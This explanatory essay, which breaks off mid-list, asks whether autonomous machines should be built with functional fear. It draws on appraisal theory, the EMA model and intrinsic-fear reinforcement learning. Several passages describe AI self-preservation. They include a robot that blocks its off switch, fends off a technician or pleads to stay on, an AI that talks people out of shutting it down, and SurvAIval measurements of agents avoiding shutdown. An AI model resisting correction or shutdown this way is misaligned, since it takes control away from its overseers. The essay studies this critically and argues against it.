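# Should Designers Build Functional Fear and Self-Preservation into Autonomous Systems?

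## What functional fear is, and how appraisal theory explains it

Functional fear is an internal state that a machine enters when it appraises something as dangerous. This state changes the machine's attention, planning and action as fear does, whether or not the machine feels anything. Psychologists have studied what fear does for animals and people since Darwin, and computer scientists have used their models to build software with emotion-like states. The subject has become more pressing because robots and programs now work unsupervised for long periods and meet dangers their designers did not anticipate. Animals rely on fear in such situations, but whether machines should have something similar is an open question, and it is harder to answer when the danger is to the machine itself.

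In a June 2025 interview for the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), Geoffrey Hinton imagined a little battle robot that sees a much more powerful one. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said it would be "really useful if it got scared". The robot would not have a frightened person's bodily reactions, but it could have the cognitive part of fear, thinking that it had better get out of there and narrowing its attention to doing so. Hinton expects people to build this in, and he thinks the robots would really have those emotions rather than simulate them.

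He discussed the robot again a month later on another podcast, in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). He added that it would need goals such as "don't get wiped out" and something like the amygdala, a brain structure that many people associate with fear. He used embarrassment to illustrate the split between the two sides of emotion. An embarrassed person goes red and also avoids the situation in future, while the robot would avoid the situation without going red.

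Hinton claims that people can build a state that serves the function of fear, and that it would be useful. He also claims that such a state is fear, but the first claim could be true without the second. He bases the second on an unusual view of what feelings are. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton thinks AI has or will have emotions*, he told an audience at King's College London that people convey a feeling by naming a hypothetical action, so that "I feel like punching Gary on the nose" conveys anger. The Decoder objected that a language model could produce such sentences from statistical patterns in its training text, and that no instrument exists to check for anything more. This objection doesn't affect the first claim, because anyone can test whether a robot gets out of the way. That is why the functional definition leaves feeling out. Whether such a state could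 also be felt is a separate dispute with its own moral stakes.

An agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals, such as Hinton's robot or a program that books flights. Its policy is the rule, usually learned, that determines its action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and comes to favour actions that have brought more reward over time. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Developers turn language models into agents by connecting them to tools such as a web browser.

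Corrigibility is a disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by authorised people. Hinton told One Decision that an off switch may not save anyone from a very intelligent AI, because the AI could talk people out of pressing the switch or interfere with its mechanism. The robot with the goal of not getting wiped out would have a reason to resist shutdown in these ways, so its goal conflicts with corrigibility.

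### From event to emotion

"Gets scared" covers several steps, and a designer has to build each of them. Appraisal theory, which the psychologists Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus pioneered in the 1960s, describes these steps in the most detail. *Appraisal theories of emotion* (Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2013) defines appraisal as the process by which an individual detects what is happening around it and evaluates what that means for its own well-being. Whether an event is frightening therefore depends on what the individual cares about. The paper divides an emotional episode into five components, each of which can affect the others: appraisal, action tendencies (the motivational component), bodily changes, outward behaviour, and subjective feeling. Hinton's robot has no bodily changes, and the functional definition sets feeling aside, which leaves appraisal, action tendencies and behaviour.

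Smith and Lazarus (1990), in *Emotion and Adaptation*, explain the function of emotion by comparing it with a reflex, which ties one specific stimulus to one fixed response. Reflexes work well in simple circumstances, but an animal may detect a predator by a smell, a sound or a moving shadow, and the same predator may be harmless when it is neither hungry nor provoked. An animal cannot have a separate reflex for every combination. Emotion puts an evaluation between the event and the response, so the animal can recognize very different signals as the same danger and respond to it in more than one way.

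Lazarus split the evaluation in two. Primary appraisal settles whether the event touches anything the individual cares about and, if so, whether it helps or thwarts it. Without a stake there is no emotion, only indifference. Secondary appraisal concerns what the individual can do. Smith and Lazarus divide it into four judgements:

- who deserves the credit or blame (accountability)
- whether one can act on the situation (problem-focused coping potential)
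- whether one could adjust psychologically to the outcome (emotion-focused coping potential)
- whether things are likely to change for any reason at all (future expectancy)

Together, the answers briefly describe the person's situation. For anxiety, the member of the fear family that they analyse, the description is "ambiguous danger/threat", and anxiety's function is to avoid potential harm.

In Klaus Scherer's model, the evaluation is a series of checks in a fixed order. *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography* lists relevance first, which includes novelty and pleasantness. The second check, implications, covers what caused the event, how probable the outcomes are, and whether it advances or obstructs a goal. The third is coping potential, and the fourth compares the event with the person's self-image and social norms. *The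 Novelty Appraisal of the Feeling of Risk in Vehicles* treats felt risk on the road as a process of fear and simplifies the checks into questions for a driver: Is the event unfamiliar? Is it unpleasant? Does it hinder my goal? Can I cope with it?

Moors and colleagues note that some appraisal theorists find the order of the checks too restrictive, and that Scherer himself lets the checks run in parallel while their preliminary results arrive in sequence. Whether or not the order holds for people, it is practical for a robot, because a relevance check that needs little computation can discard most events before the robot begins the more demanding estimate of whether it can cope.

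A third scheme, set out by Ortony, Clore and Collins in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (second edition, 2022), was meant from early on to be a model of emotion that programmers could compute. On this account, people evaluate events against goals, actions against standards, and objects against tastes. Fear is a reaction to events, defined as "a negative feeling about an envisaged undesirable event", and the chapter *Reactions to Events* pairs it with hope, its counterpart for good prospects. Frightened people always envisage something bad, but their hearts do not always race, so bodily signs are not essential to fear. This suits Hinton's case, because a machine's lack of a heart would not rule out fear.

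This account is also very thin. Without the word "feeling", it describes only a goal and a prediction that the goal will be set back, and any chess program has both.

Nico Frijda's concept of action tendencies describes the last stage of the process, from emotion to behaviour. An action tendency is a readiness for a kind of behaviour, such as freezing, fleeing or seeking help, but the individual still has to choose the act. Smith and Lazarus treat the link between appraisal pattern and action tendency as biologically fixed, but hold that culture and personality affect both what frightens someone and what the frightened person does. For example, an anxious person wants the threat gone. Running away achieves that, but staying put and watching closely, or striking first, may also achieve it.

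According to appraisal theory, which best explains fear, being scared does not necessarily lead to running away. Hinton says his little robot "got scared and ran away", as though one followed from the other, and his example gives too little attention to the possibility that a scared robot would strike first. A designer who wants a machine that retreats has to build the retreat as well as the fear.

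### Fear or anger

Fear and anger both start when something that matters is going badly. *Emotion appraisal dimensions inferred from vocal expressions are consistent across cultures*, which compares listeners in Australia and India, uses earlier literature to predict that the two emotions are similar in novelty, urgency, unpleasantness and obstruction of goals, but that power is high in anger and low in fear. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* reports that Scherer's model predicts fear to be very sudden, very obstructive, and very low in power or control. The model doesn't specify pleasantness for fear, so it allows for a pleasant thing to be frightening.

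"Power or control" covers two different things, and the difference matters for machines. *Appraisals Generate Specific Configurations of Facial Muscle Movements in a Gambling Task* defines control as the degree to which human action could change the outcome, and power as one's own ability to change it. The table combines those predictions with the functions that Smith and Lazarus assign to each emotion. For fear, it uses the function they assign to anxiety.

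| Emotion | Could anyone change the outcome? | Could I? | What the emotion motivates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Yes | No | Avoiding the harm |
| Anger | Yes | Yes | Removing its source |
| Sadness | No | No | Letting go, seeking help |

Smith and Lazarus distinguish anger from anxiety differently than Scherer does. They link anger to blaming someone else, and anxiety to poor or uncertain coping. The two accounts often agree, but they differ when a strong person wrongs a weak one. The weak person should be afraid on Scherer's account and angry on Lazarus's, and real people in that position are often both.

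If Scherer's version is roughly right, fear depends on judging oneself to be weak. If a robot's estimate of its own power rises and nothing else changes, the pattern shifts from fear to anger, and the tendency shifts from escaping to removing the obstacle. Hinton's little robot runs from the big one, but the big one has no reason to run from it, even with identical software. So a designer who relies on fear to make a machine back off is relying on the machine to rate itself as weak, and that rating should change as the machine improves. These patterns come from research on human faces and voices, so they are only hypotheses about machines. But a designer who copies the theory into a machine also copies fear's dependence on perceived weakness, unless they deliberately leave it out.

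### Barrett's objection, and what survives it

Lisa Feldman Barrett rejects an assumption behind much of this work, that "fear" names one kind of process with a characteristic signature. According to her theory of constructed emotion, instances of fear vary so much in body and behaviour that they share no strong statistical regularity. People group them under a concept, which they acquire with the help of language and which the brain uses to make sense of very different episodes. Other researchers have proposed a compromise in which the older basic emotion theory would explain emotions as regulatory states of the body and Barrett's theory would explain feelings. *The Theory of Constructed Emotion: More Than a Feeling* (Barrett, Atzil and colleagues, 2025) responds to that proposal, and its subtitle suggests that they think the theory explains more than feelings.

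If Barrett is right, the brain contains no fear module for engineers to copy. Hinton's artificial amygdala looks doubtful even under appraisal theory. Moors and colleagues cite research linking the amygdala to novelty, goal relevance and pleasantness, and add that it may have other functions. A robot with a faithful copy of the amygdala might detect that the big robot is relevant to its goals but still need several other parts to make it run away.

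Appraisal theory is less vulnerable than it looks, because its supporters already accept that the same event can frighten one person and bore another. They hold that the link between appraisal and emotion is stable. They disagree, however, about whether fear has to exist as a single thing. Moors and colleagues describe two camps. In the first, which includes Lazarus, the appraisals form a pattern, the pattern determines the emotion, and the emotion determines everything else. In the second, which includes Scherer and Phoebe Ellsworth, each appraisal acts directly on some of the other components, and no representation of "fear" need come in between. On the second view, a machine could do everything Hinton describes without containing any variable that an engineer could label as fear and turn down.

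A designer can write a program that evaluates events against goals and coping ability, and acts on the result, without first settling what human fear is. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) built such an agent in small simulated worlds. The agent computed six appraisals at every step, including coping potential, *c* = 1 − *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of threats in the world and *k* is the number in view. To model anxiety, Prasad penalized low coping potential by replacing the agent's ordinary reward *r* with *r* − *w*(1 − *c*), where *w* sets the strength of the penalty.

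In the test, agents could choose between a valuable goal at the end of a corridor lined with lava and a much less valuable one in the open. An ordinary agent chose the risky goal 73% of the time. With the penalty at its highest weight, the anxious agent never chose it, though it still completed the task. Prasad then shuffled the appraisals so that the penalty kept its size and frequency but no longer matched the agent's actual situation, and the avoidance almost disappeared. The fear-like behaviour therefore depended on an appraisal of real circumstances, not just on the size and frequency of the penalty. After Prasad removed the penalty, the agent kept avoiding the lava until graded exposure reversed the behaviour.

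Prasad's "coping potential" is a count of visible dangers. Substituting the formula for *c* into the reward gives a penalty of *wk*/*n*, the weight times the share of threats in view. Appraisal in Lazarus's sense also depends on what the agent can do about a threat, and no term in the penalty represents that. A fair test of the coping idea would need two agents that face the same lava with different abilities to cross it.

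*Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, finds that most appraisal theories provide no explicit, quantifiable rule for turning appraisals into the intensity of an emotion. Some systems use a weighted formula of their own instead. So a designer can learn from appraisal theory what to measure and roughly which pattern counts as fear, but still has to decide how frightened the robot should be and what it should then do.

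### What functional fear is not

A robot that calculates a 4% chance of falling and carries on exactly as before has only estimated a risk. In Smith and Lazarus's terms, that estimate is knowledge of the situation. They separate knowledge from appraisal because two people can agree on all the facts and still react with different emotions when different things are at stake for them. An estimate becomes part of functional fear when the machine weighs it against its goals and ability to cope, and the result changes what the machine attends to and plans.

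Even a full appraisal is not functional fear if no such effects follow from it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adapts checks much like Scherer's to govern when an AI system may act on a person's behalf. In that framework, potential harm corresponds broadly to relevance and obstruction, and action risk is close to coping. The paper does not try to model emotion. It uses the evaluation only to permit or block actions, which may be all that many applications need.

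A hard safety rule works like a reflex. An emergency stop that cuts the motors whenever something comes within 20 centimetres will trigger for a plastic bag just as it does for a child. This rigidity is useful because an inspector can test the rule exhaustively and know what it will do. Functional fear makes a machine's behaviour less certain but helps it cope with dangers nobody listed, and for some machines that benefit doesn't justify the lost certainty.

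Displays of fear are the easiest to mistake for functional fear. A toy robot can tremble and widen its eyes while its planning software runs unchanged, and a language model can write that it is terrified with no effect on its later choices. A warehouse robot, in contrast, might reroute, slow down and scan for exits without showing anything a person would recognise as fear. The functional definition leaves open whether any of these systems feels fear.

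These borders are not sharp. Smith and Lazarus suspect that "emotion" is a fuzzy category with borderline members, and a route planner that adds a penalty for danger already has a trace of functional fear. It is reasonable to call a machine's response functional fear when one evaluation changes several things together, such as where the sensors point, how far ahead the machine plans and which actions it prepares. If only the route changes, "risk-sensitive" is the better term.

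### A delivery robot on the steps

Suppose a four-legged robot is carrying a parcel up the outside steps of a house. Its designer has given it three concerns: to hurt nobody, to deliver the parcel, and not to break.

The fourth step is icy. If the robot fell, it could smash the parcel, damage itself and hit anyone standing below, so the event bears on all three concerns. Nobody is to blame. The robot has little power over the situation at walking pace and much more if it slows down, so its coping potential depends on the action it is considering. Mild functional fear would make the robot attend to its feet, shorten its stride and prepare to call for help.

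Then a dog runs at the robot, barking. This is sudden and obstructive, and the dog's next move is hard to predict. The robot weighs forty kilograms and could knock the dog down the steps, so an estimate of power that counts only physical force is high, and the appraisal pattern shifts towards anger. Scherer's last check, on norms, should rule that response out. A designer could also define coping potential as what the robot can do without hurting anyone. The robot's coping potential is then low, so it responds with fear, and backing away looks sensible.

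Finally, a technician walks up and reaches for the off switch. The robot's appraisal depends almost entirely on the concerns the designer gave it. If its only concern is keeping people safe, being switched off on level ground doesn't threaten that, and no fear arises. If its concerns include delivering the parcel, the technician is an obstacle, because the robot can't deliver the parcel while it is off. This is instrumental self-preservation, and it arises without anyone designing it. If the designer adds a fourth concern, a built-in survival drive, the robot values staying in operation for its own sake, and the technician is a threat even after the parcel has been delivered. The robot will then step back if it rates itself weak, or may push the technician's hand away if it rates itself strong.

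Stepping back is the same movement that looked sensible with the dog. Here it keeps an authorised person from switching the machine off.

The example therefore varies in what the robot appraises as threatened (the object of its fear) and in what the fear makes the robot do. The table shows the combinations.

| Object of fear | Slow down | Ask | Retreat | Resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | Climbs slowly because a child is standing below | Asks the owner to hold the dog | Backs away before the dog bites someone | Refuses to switch off on the ice until it has sat down, in case it falls on the child |
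| The task | Climbs slowly to protect the parcel | Offers to leave the parcel at the gate | Gives up on the steps and tries the back door | Fends off the technician until it has delivered the parcel |
| The hardware | Shortens its stride to spare a joint | Reports a slipping foot to the operator | Backs away from the dog's teeth | Kicks the dog |
| Its own continued operation | Stalls as the technician approaches | Pleads to stay on | Steps out of the technician's reach | Blocks the switch |

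Whether designers should build functional fear may depend on the case. There is little reason to object to a machine that slows down for a child, but one that blocks its off switch is hard to defend. Much of the disagreement about fearful machines arises because people have different cases in mind.

In the upper rows, a designer can choose any response from slowing down to retreating without interfering with anyone's authority over the machine. But all four cells in the bottom row work against the shutdown, because even stalling is a form of shutdown resistance. Asking is also suspect, given Hinton's worry about machines that talk people out of switching them off. A robot could still reasonably ask whether the technician has authority to switch it off, but that question serves the people in charge of the robot and doesn't require it to fear for its own operation.

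The top right cell is the hardest case. The robot delays shutdown for a few seconds so that it can sit down first, to protect a child, and it may be right to do so. But a technician at the foot of the steps can't easily check that reason, and a machine with worse goals could give the same one.

Early measurements suggest that these objects vary separately in practice. *SurvAIval* (2026) tests AI agents that use tools over several turns, and it includes pairs of scenarios that pose the same decision and differ only in who bears the loss. In two of the pairs, agents preserved themselves more when the loss was their own. But a loss to other people also raised self-preservation, and agents protected an ordinary tool at least as often as they protected themselves. With every pressure in the test set high, 30% of episodes showed self-preservation; the agent cited its own fate in 10% of all episodes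 and the task in 12%. Lowering the stakes cut the share of episodes citing the agent's fate by seven percentage points without changing the share citing the task. Lowering the agent's autonomy cut the task share by six points without changing the other. The reason an agent cites may not be what caused its behavior. Still, an operator who saw only that the agent had avoided being switched off would not know which row of the table applied, and a machine that overvalues its task probably needs a different repair from one that fears for itself.

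## What engineered emotion modules have achieved

Programmers have been turning appraisal into software since the early 1990s. The result is usually an emotion module, a component that computes emotion-like states and feeds them into an agent's decisions or its expression. As *Formalizing Cognitive Appraisal* points out, psychologists rarely describe the mental operations in appraisal as algorithms, so programmers fill the gaps with methods from artificial intelligence. How well a module works therefore may not show whether the theory behind it is correct.

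Early emotion modules needed separate rules for each subject. In *Evaluating the modeling and use of emotion in virtual humans*, Gratch and Marsella give the example of Clark Elliott's Affective Reasoner, which needed a rule that a goal in a football match is desirable if the agent favours the team that scored. Such a program can't fear a danger its programmer didn't foresee, and unforeseen dangers are the main reason to want fear in a machine. Gratch and Marsella designed EMA ("EMotion and Adaptation") to be more general. It follows Smith and Lazarus's theory and works out its appraisals from the agent's own plans, whatever they are about. They built it for virtual humans, simulated characters with whom people can practise stressful conversations.

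### How EMA works

In *EMA*, Marsella and Gratch (2009) explain their model using an accident in their laboratory. They were filming two actors for a study of gestures when a pigeon flew in through the window. Within 2.6 seconds, the actor holding an umbrella looked surprised and then afraid, backed away, raised the umbrella as if to hit the bird, lowered the umbrella, and stepped forward to help the bird. They then wrote a simulation in which an agent goes through much the same sequence.

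EMA keeps a record of what has happened, what is true now and what may happen next. It gives possible events probabilities and gives outcomes that matter utilities, which measure how good or bad they are. Planning and perception update this record, sometimes slowly, but appraisal is fast and automatic. For every item in the record that matters to the agent, EMA computes how desirable and likely it is, whether the agent could have expected it, who caused it, and whether the agent has an action that could change it. Simple rules then attach emotion labels. An undesirable outcome counts as fear if it is possible but not certain, as sadness if it is certain, and as anger if someone else caused it and the agent has some control over it.

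The intensity of fear is the probability of the harm multiplied by the importance of the goal it threatens. For example, suppose an agent values staying uninjured at 100 and thinks there is a 50% chance that the bird will attack and a 50% chance that an attack would injure it. Its fear is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25. EMA adds a mood term that grows with the agent's other fears, so an agent that is already fearful reacts more strongly to a new threat. The strongest of the emotions the agent has just been considering determines how it copes.

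The simulated encounter with the pigeon runs as follows:

1. The bird hits the window. Nothing in the agent's record predicted the sound, so it is surprised and turns to look.
2. After 200 milliseconds, the agent sees the bird approaching and infers that it may attack.
3. Injury would be very bad and is not yet certain. Hitting the bird would stop it, but the bird is too close for a proper swing, so controllability is low. The label is fear, and the agent runs away.
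4. After another 300 milliseconds, the agent is far enough away to use the umbrella. Controllability rises, and the fear turns into anger.
5. The agent makes a plan to raise the umbrella and strike.
6. The bird gets caught in the other actor's hair. The probability of an attack falls to zero, so the agent abandons its plan and helps the bird.

In the fourth step, the agent shifts from fear to anger, as appraisal theory predicts when an individual's power rises. The shift happened because the agent's own retreat gave it room to attack, not because the bird became more provoking. A designer who chooses this architecture to make a robot back away from danger should expect that the robot may retreat only far enough to fight.

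Unlike Prasad's anxious agents, EMA does estimate what the agent could do about a threat.

EMA generated less of the sequence than it might seem. It could not recognize intentions, so Marsella and Gratch added a special rule that made the agent infer that the bird might attack. They also had to specify by hand that running away "avoids" an attack, as anyone writing an EMA scenario must. They set the timings themselves, which gave them a lot of freedom to match the video. Even so, the model predicted that the agent would be angry about the bird's injury, while the real actor seemed concerned for it. Marsella and Gratch acknowledge all this and present the example as an illustration rather than a test.

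Some of EMA's coping strategies would be dangerous in a robot, so a more human emotion module is not necessarily a safer one. People who have little control over a threat often change their beliefs or priorities instead of the situation. EMA therefore includes wishful thinking, which lowers the agent's estimate of the probability of harm, and distancing, which lowers the importance of the threatened goal. A delivery robot that used wishful thinking to lower its estimate of how slippery a step was would be less afraid and more likely to fall. Distancing would be worse if it made the robot give less importance to the safety of a child standing below.

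### Tests against human emotions

In 2004, Gratch and Marsella complained that researchers studying virtual humans relied largely on asking people how "believable" a character was, without agreeing on what the word meant. In one health program, people found a cartoon character highly believable although its designers had deliberately made it unrealistic.

Gratch and Marsella instead compared EMA with a clinical questionnaire that tracks how healthy adults react as a stressful situation develops. In one of its episodes, a person can't find an important certificate, still can't find it days later, and finally has to manage without it. They translated the questionnaire's four types of episode into EMA and changed the probabilities at each stage. For a setback the agent might still reverse, the chance of success started at 66%, fell to 33%, and ended at either zero or 100%. EMA fully matched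 seven of the nine trends in the human data and partly matched the other two. In one of the partial matches, the questionnaire predicts more sadness when a loss is looming than after a reversible setback, but EMA produced only fear until the loss was certain. Gratch and Marsella had some freedom in translating the episodes, and they compared EMA with average reactions, so the result doesn't mean EMA can predict how a particular person will react.

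In *Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion*, Gratch, Marsella and colleagues (2009) ran a more demanding test to find which formula best predicts how strongly people feel an emotion, given what is at stake and how likely it is. They recruited 107 people in Los Angeles to play the board game Battleship for up to $10, depending on the result. The opponent secretly worked for the researchers and used a hidden camera to control who won. At the start, middle and end of the game, players rated their emotions, their chance of winning and how much they cared about winning. The analysis covers 101 of the players.

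Let *U* be how much a player cares about winning and *P* the chance of winning. Two of the formulas for fear were:

- Expected utility: fear = *a* × *U*^*p* × (1 − *P*)^*q* + *b*
- Additive: fear = *a* × *U*^*p* + *b* × (1 − *P*)^*q*

The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. In the usual version of the first formula, *b* is zero, so a player who doesn't care about winning feels no fear, however badly the game is going. In the second formula, a bad position causes fear whether or not the player cares about winning. The table gives the fit of each formula as *r*², where 1 is a perfect fit.

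| Emotion | Expected utility | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.922 | 0.295 |
| Hope | 0.932 | 0.596 |
| Sadness | 0.829 | 0.685 |
| Joy | 0.801 | 0.766 |

Formulas that multiplied the stake by the probability predicted players' fear much better than formulas that added them. Halfway through a losing game, the quarter of players who had most wanted to win reported an average fear of 25.6 out of 100, compared with 3.6 for the quarter who had least wanted to win. A third type of formula, based on how much the chance of winning had just changed, did worse than always guessing the average.

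These figures probably overstate the formula's accuracy. Gratch and colleagues fitted it to the averages of four groups of players, which hides differences between individuals. They also relied on what players said they felt, and they were testing their own model against its competitors. The results on coping were mixed. Losing players came to care less about winning, as EMA predicts, but did not wishfully overestimate their chances.

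If the multiplying formula is right, a machine that places no value on its own operation would not fear being switched off, however likely that was. An additive module could register fear even with nothing at stake. But setting the value of the machine's operation to zero would not remove instrumental self-preservation, because EMA also gives derived value to anything that helps the agent reach a goal.

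### Cathexis, Kismet, FAtiMA and belief-desire-intention agents

Other architectures had different purposes, so human likeness is not always the right test for them. Velásquez's Cathexis system, described in *When Robots Weep* in the late 1990s, combined emotions with drives and behaviours. Its agents acquired emotional memories, which then biased their decisions. Velásquez used it to control several simulated agents and a pet robot, Yuppy. This showed that an emotional architecture could run a robot, but showing that emotions improved the robot's choices would require a comparison with the same robot without them. Cathexis did poorly as a model of people in the Battleship study because it adds its appraisal factors together.

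*Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) reports that this line of work later formed the basis for Kismet, a robotic head with a movable face that Cynthia Breazeal built to interact with people. A frightened expression on such a social robot works if someone who has come too close backs away. It should therefore be judged by how people respond, and a good result would be little evidence that fear helps a robot deal with a fire or a cliff edge.

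FAtiMA is the architecture behind FearNot!, a program in which virtual schoolchildren act out bullying so that real pupils can learn to deal with it. FearNot! and EMA calculate fear in roughly the same way, and were the only two systems consistent with the Battleship results. Humanlike fear is a sensible aim for this program, since pupils will learn little from a victim whose fear they can't understand.

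Belief-desire-intention agents have beliefs about the world, desires for how it should be, and intentions, which are plans they have committed to. Intentions keep an agent from constantly reconsidering everything, but they can also keep it on a plan that has become dangerous. Fear could prompt the agent to reconsider when that happens. Brännström and Nieves (2026), in *Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming*, report that researchers have added emotions to these agents in several ways but still have trouble implementing constraints such as emotion regulation. This is a serious gap because a robot that can become afraid also needs a reliable way to calm down.

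Brännström and Nieves wrote a language in which a designer can forbid certain changes in a human user's emotional state. A program then checks whole sequences of actions against the rule. A designer might be able to check a machine's own emotions in the same way, as long as the machine represents them explicitly.

### Task performance and safety

Moerland and colleagues reviewed 52 papers that combine emotion with reinforcement learning. Designers usually derived the agents' emotions either from appraisal or from homeostasis, which means keeping an internal quantity such as battery charge within a healthy range. They give three reasons for adding emotion to learning agents, none of which is safety: emotions may help agents learn more efficiently, they can make robots easier for people to understand, and psychologists can use the agents to test their theories.

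Some evidence suggests that emotion modules improve performance, but little of it concerns danger. Gratch and Marsella mention an experiment by Matthias Scheutz in which simulated agents with an emotion process made more adaptive decisions while foraging. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collects more recent examples. Adding emotion to one memory system raised its accuracy from 46.1% to 51.1% on one dataset and from 80.0% to 89.3% on another, but the system's task was to recognize people's emotions. A path planner that adjusted a robot's speed and distance to its emotional state produced significantly different speeds and completion times, though these were not necessarily improvements. Users found a robot that apologized and gave emotional feedback more personable than a neutral version, but the emotional version took significantly longer to finish the job.

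The closest example to functional fear is an iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, with a battery sensor. As its charge runs down, it does less and moves more cautiously, because running out of energy would stop it from completing its task. This behaviour is useful, but a simple rule to save power below 20% might work as well. An experiment would have to compare the two to show that anything like anxiety was needed.

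*Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* surveys 298 studies, of which 32% are about recognizing human emotions, 30% about expressing emotions, and only 25% about how an agent generates emotions and uses them in its own thinking. The survey lists computing appraisal variables and getting such models to work at larger scales among the unsolved problems.

Li and colleagues rated the progress of twelve functions of artificial emotion. They considered only one of them mature, which was generating text or other output in a requested emotional style. They rated five as absent:

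- truthful reports by a system about its own emotional state
- standard measures for comparing emotion modules
- internal needs that produce self-preserving behaviour
- a complete system that combines appraisal, memory, planning, expression and learning
- a safety governor, which would suppress or disable an emotion module whose responses went out of bounds

Two coauthors assigned these ratings using their own criteria, and "absent" seems too strong in at least one case. Moerland and colleagues treat homeostasis as one of the main sources of emotion in learning agents, and the cautious iCub appears to be an example of it. So the rating for the safety governor is better evidence that such governors are rare than that nobody has built one. Still, after some thirty years of research on emotion modules, two experts looked for a safety governor and did not find one.

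Li and colleagues want limits on both the strength and the type of artificial emotions, and are particularly worried about rage and "cold panic". They are right to include the type, because intensity is a poor guide to danger. Even a mild fear of shutdown could make a robot evade a technician. A governor would have to account for what the machine feared and what it was about to do, as well as how strong the fear was.

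### Does intelligence need emotion?

If intelligent machines need emotion, designers can only try to make it safe. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought the real question was "whether machines can be intelligent without any emotion" (quoted by Li and colleagues). Rosalind Picard, who named the field of affective computing, argued that computers may need emotional mechanisms to make good decisions. Much of the evidence comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who described people who failed at work and in their social lives after brain damage impaired their emotional processing.

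Damasio's patients are good evidence that human brains rely on emotion to make decisions, but much weaker evidence that machines would need it too. A petrol car stops if someone cuts its fuel line, but an electric car runs without one. Critics also point to AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players without any emotional mechanism.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks autonomous machines will inevitably have equivalents of emotions. According to Li and colleagues, he means signals of how bad a situation is and predictions of how it will turn out. AlphaGo had a network that predicted who would win from any position, so by this standard it had at least part of an emotion. Minsky's claim is then nearly true by definition, and gives designers no reason to add anything they wouldn't have built anyway.

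Li and colleagues take the middle position that narrow tools don't need emotion but highly autonomous systems may. This has become harder to defend because language-model agents now plan, use tools and revise their plans over long tasks, though their developers installed no emotion modules. Training may have unintentionally produced something similar, which would fit a different account of why machines might have emotions.

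The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman argues that a robot with several goals and limited time needs a way to interrupt its current task when something more urgent comes up. Such a mechanism can produce states much like fear. It can also interrupt so often that the robot gets nothing done, just as a computer with too many programs open may spend most of its time switching between them. Nobody builds that state into a computer, and computing doesn't require it. In Sloman's view, intelligence needs the control mechanisms, and emotions may be side effects of them.

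EMA fits this view better than Minsky's. Marsella and Gratch say that its emotion labels are mainly a convenience, and that the pattern of appraisals determines how the agent copes. Without the word "fear", EMA would lose its mood adjustment and its link to facial expressions, but the agent would still run from the bird. Its behavior depends on estimates of probability, value and control, and on rules about what to do next.

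The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa (2017), in *Do Intelligent Robots Need Emotion?*, argues that adding a few emotional components to a robot is not enough, and that designers should integrate emotion with every part of the architecture. He and Sloman disagree about whether designers should aim for emotion at all, but neither thinks of it as a separate part. The safety governor is supposed to suspend "the relevant module" when an emotion becomes dangerous, but if fear is built into a robot's perception, memory and planning, there may be no way to turn it off without turning off the robot. Even if Pessoa is right that integrated emotion works better, a cautious designer might prefer a separate module because it is easier to inspect and disable.

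Researchers could settle some of this by building two robots with the same danger estimates and the same ability to interrupt themselves, and letting fear also influence memory and attention in only one. If the other robot did just as well, the designer could leave the fear out.

### Appraisal as a gate on action

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* describes a personal assistant that uses appraisal to decide whether to act at all. In the main example, the assistant notices a critical warning from a system at its user's workplace. Relatives are also sending one message after another about an event at school, and a health alert points out that the user has been inactive for several hours. The warning comes first, the health alert can wait for a pause, and the assistant can summarize the messages later. If the messages said that one of the children was on the way to hospital, they would come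 first, and the assistant might send the warning to a colleague. It can also ask, keep watching, or deliberately do nothing.

The assistant appraises these events mainly by what matters to the user, under a mandate that the user can revoke. The paper also proposes that every agent have an identifiable owner who can shut it down in practice. This arrangement provides some of the benefits of fear, such as noticing what is urgent and holding back when unsure, without requiring the machine to value its own survival. But the agent still monitors its own condition, and a designer who told it to protect that condition would reintroduce the problem of self-preservation.

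The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments. The obvious first test would compare it with a plain list of permitted actions, which is much easier to check and may prevent just as much harm.

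## Fear as a learned estimate of danger

Whoever writes an EMA scenario must specify by hand which actions avoid which threats. A learning agent can instead learn from experience which situations tend to end badly. Reinforcement learning researchers have called this "fear" since at least 2016. They usually mean a fear model, which learns to predict imminent danger and lowers the value of an action or state accordingly. Much of the evidence on whether engineered fear makes machines safer comes from such systems, mostly in simulated driving.

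### Why agents forget catastrophes

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first posted in 2016) presents a method for addressing a flaw in deep Q-networks (DQNs). A DQN is a neural network that estimates the Q-value of each action, which is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now. The network learns from the agent's experiences, which contain hardly any catastrophes once the agent has learned to avoid them. Its estimates for dangerous states then drift until the agent enters those states again. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians every so often to remember to avoid them. Harsher punishment doesn't solve the problem, because the punishments drop out of the training data along with the crashes.

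They built a very simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show this. A player stands on a hill and moves a small step left or right each turn, with some random noise. The reward is the player's height, and falling off either end is a catastrophe. The solution is to move right when below a certain point and left when above it. A DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it came to always move right, and fell off.

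Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability *F* that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. It works as follows:

1. When a catastrophe happens, the agent stores the last few states before it, up to the fear radius, in a danger buffer.
2. It stores the earlier states of that episode in a safe buffer.
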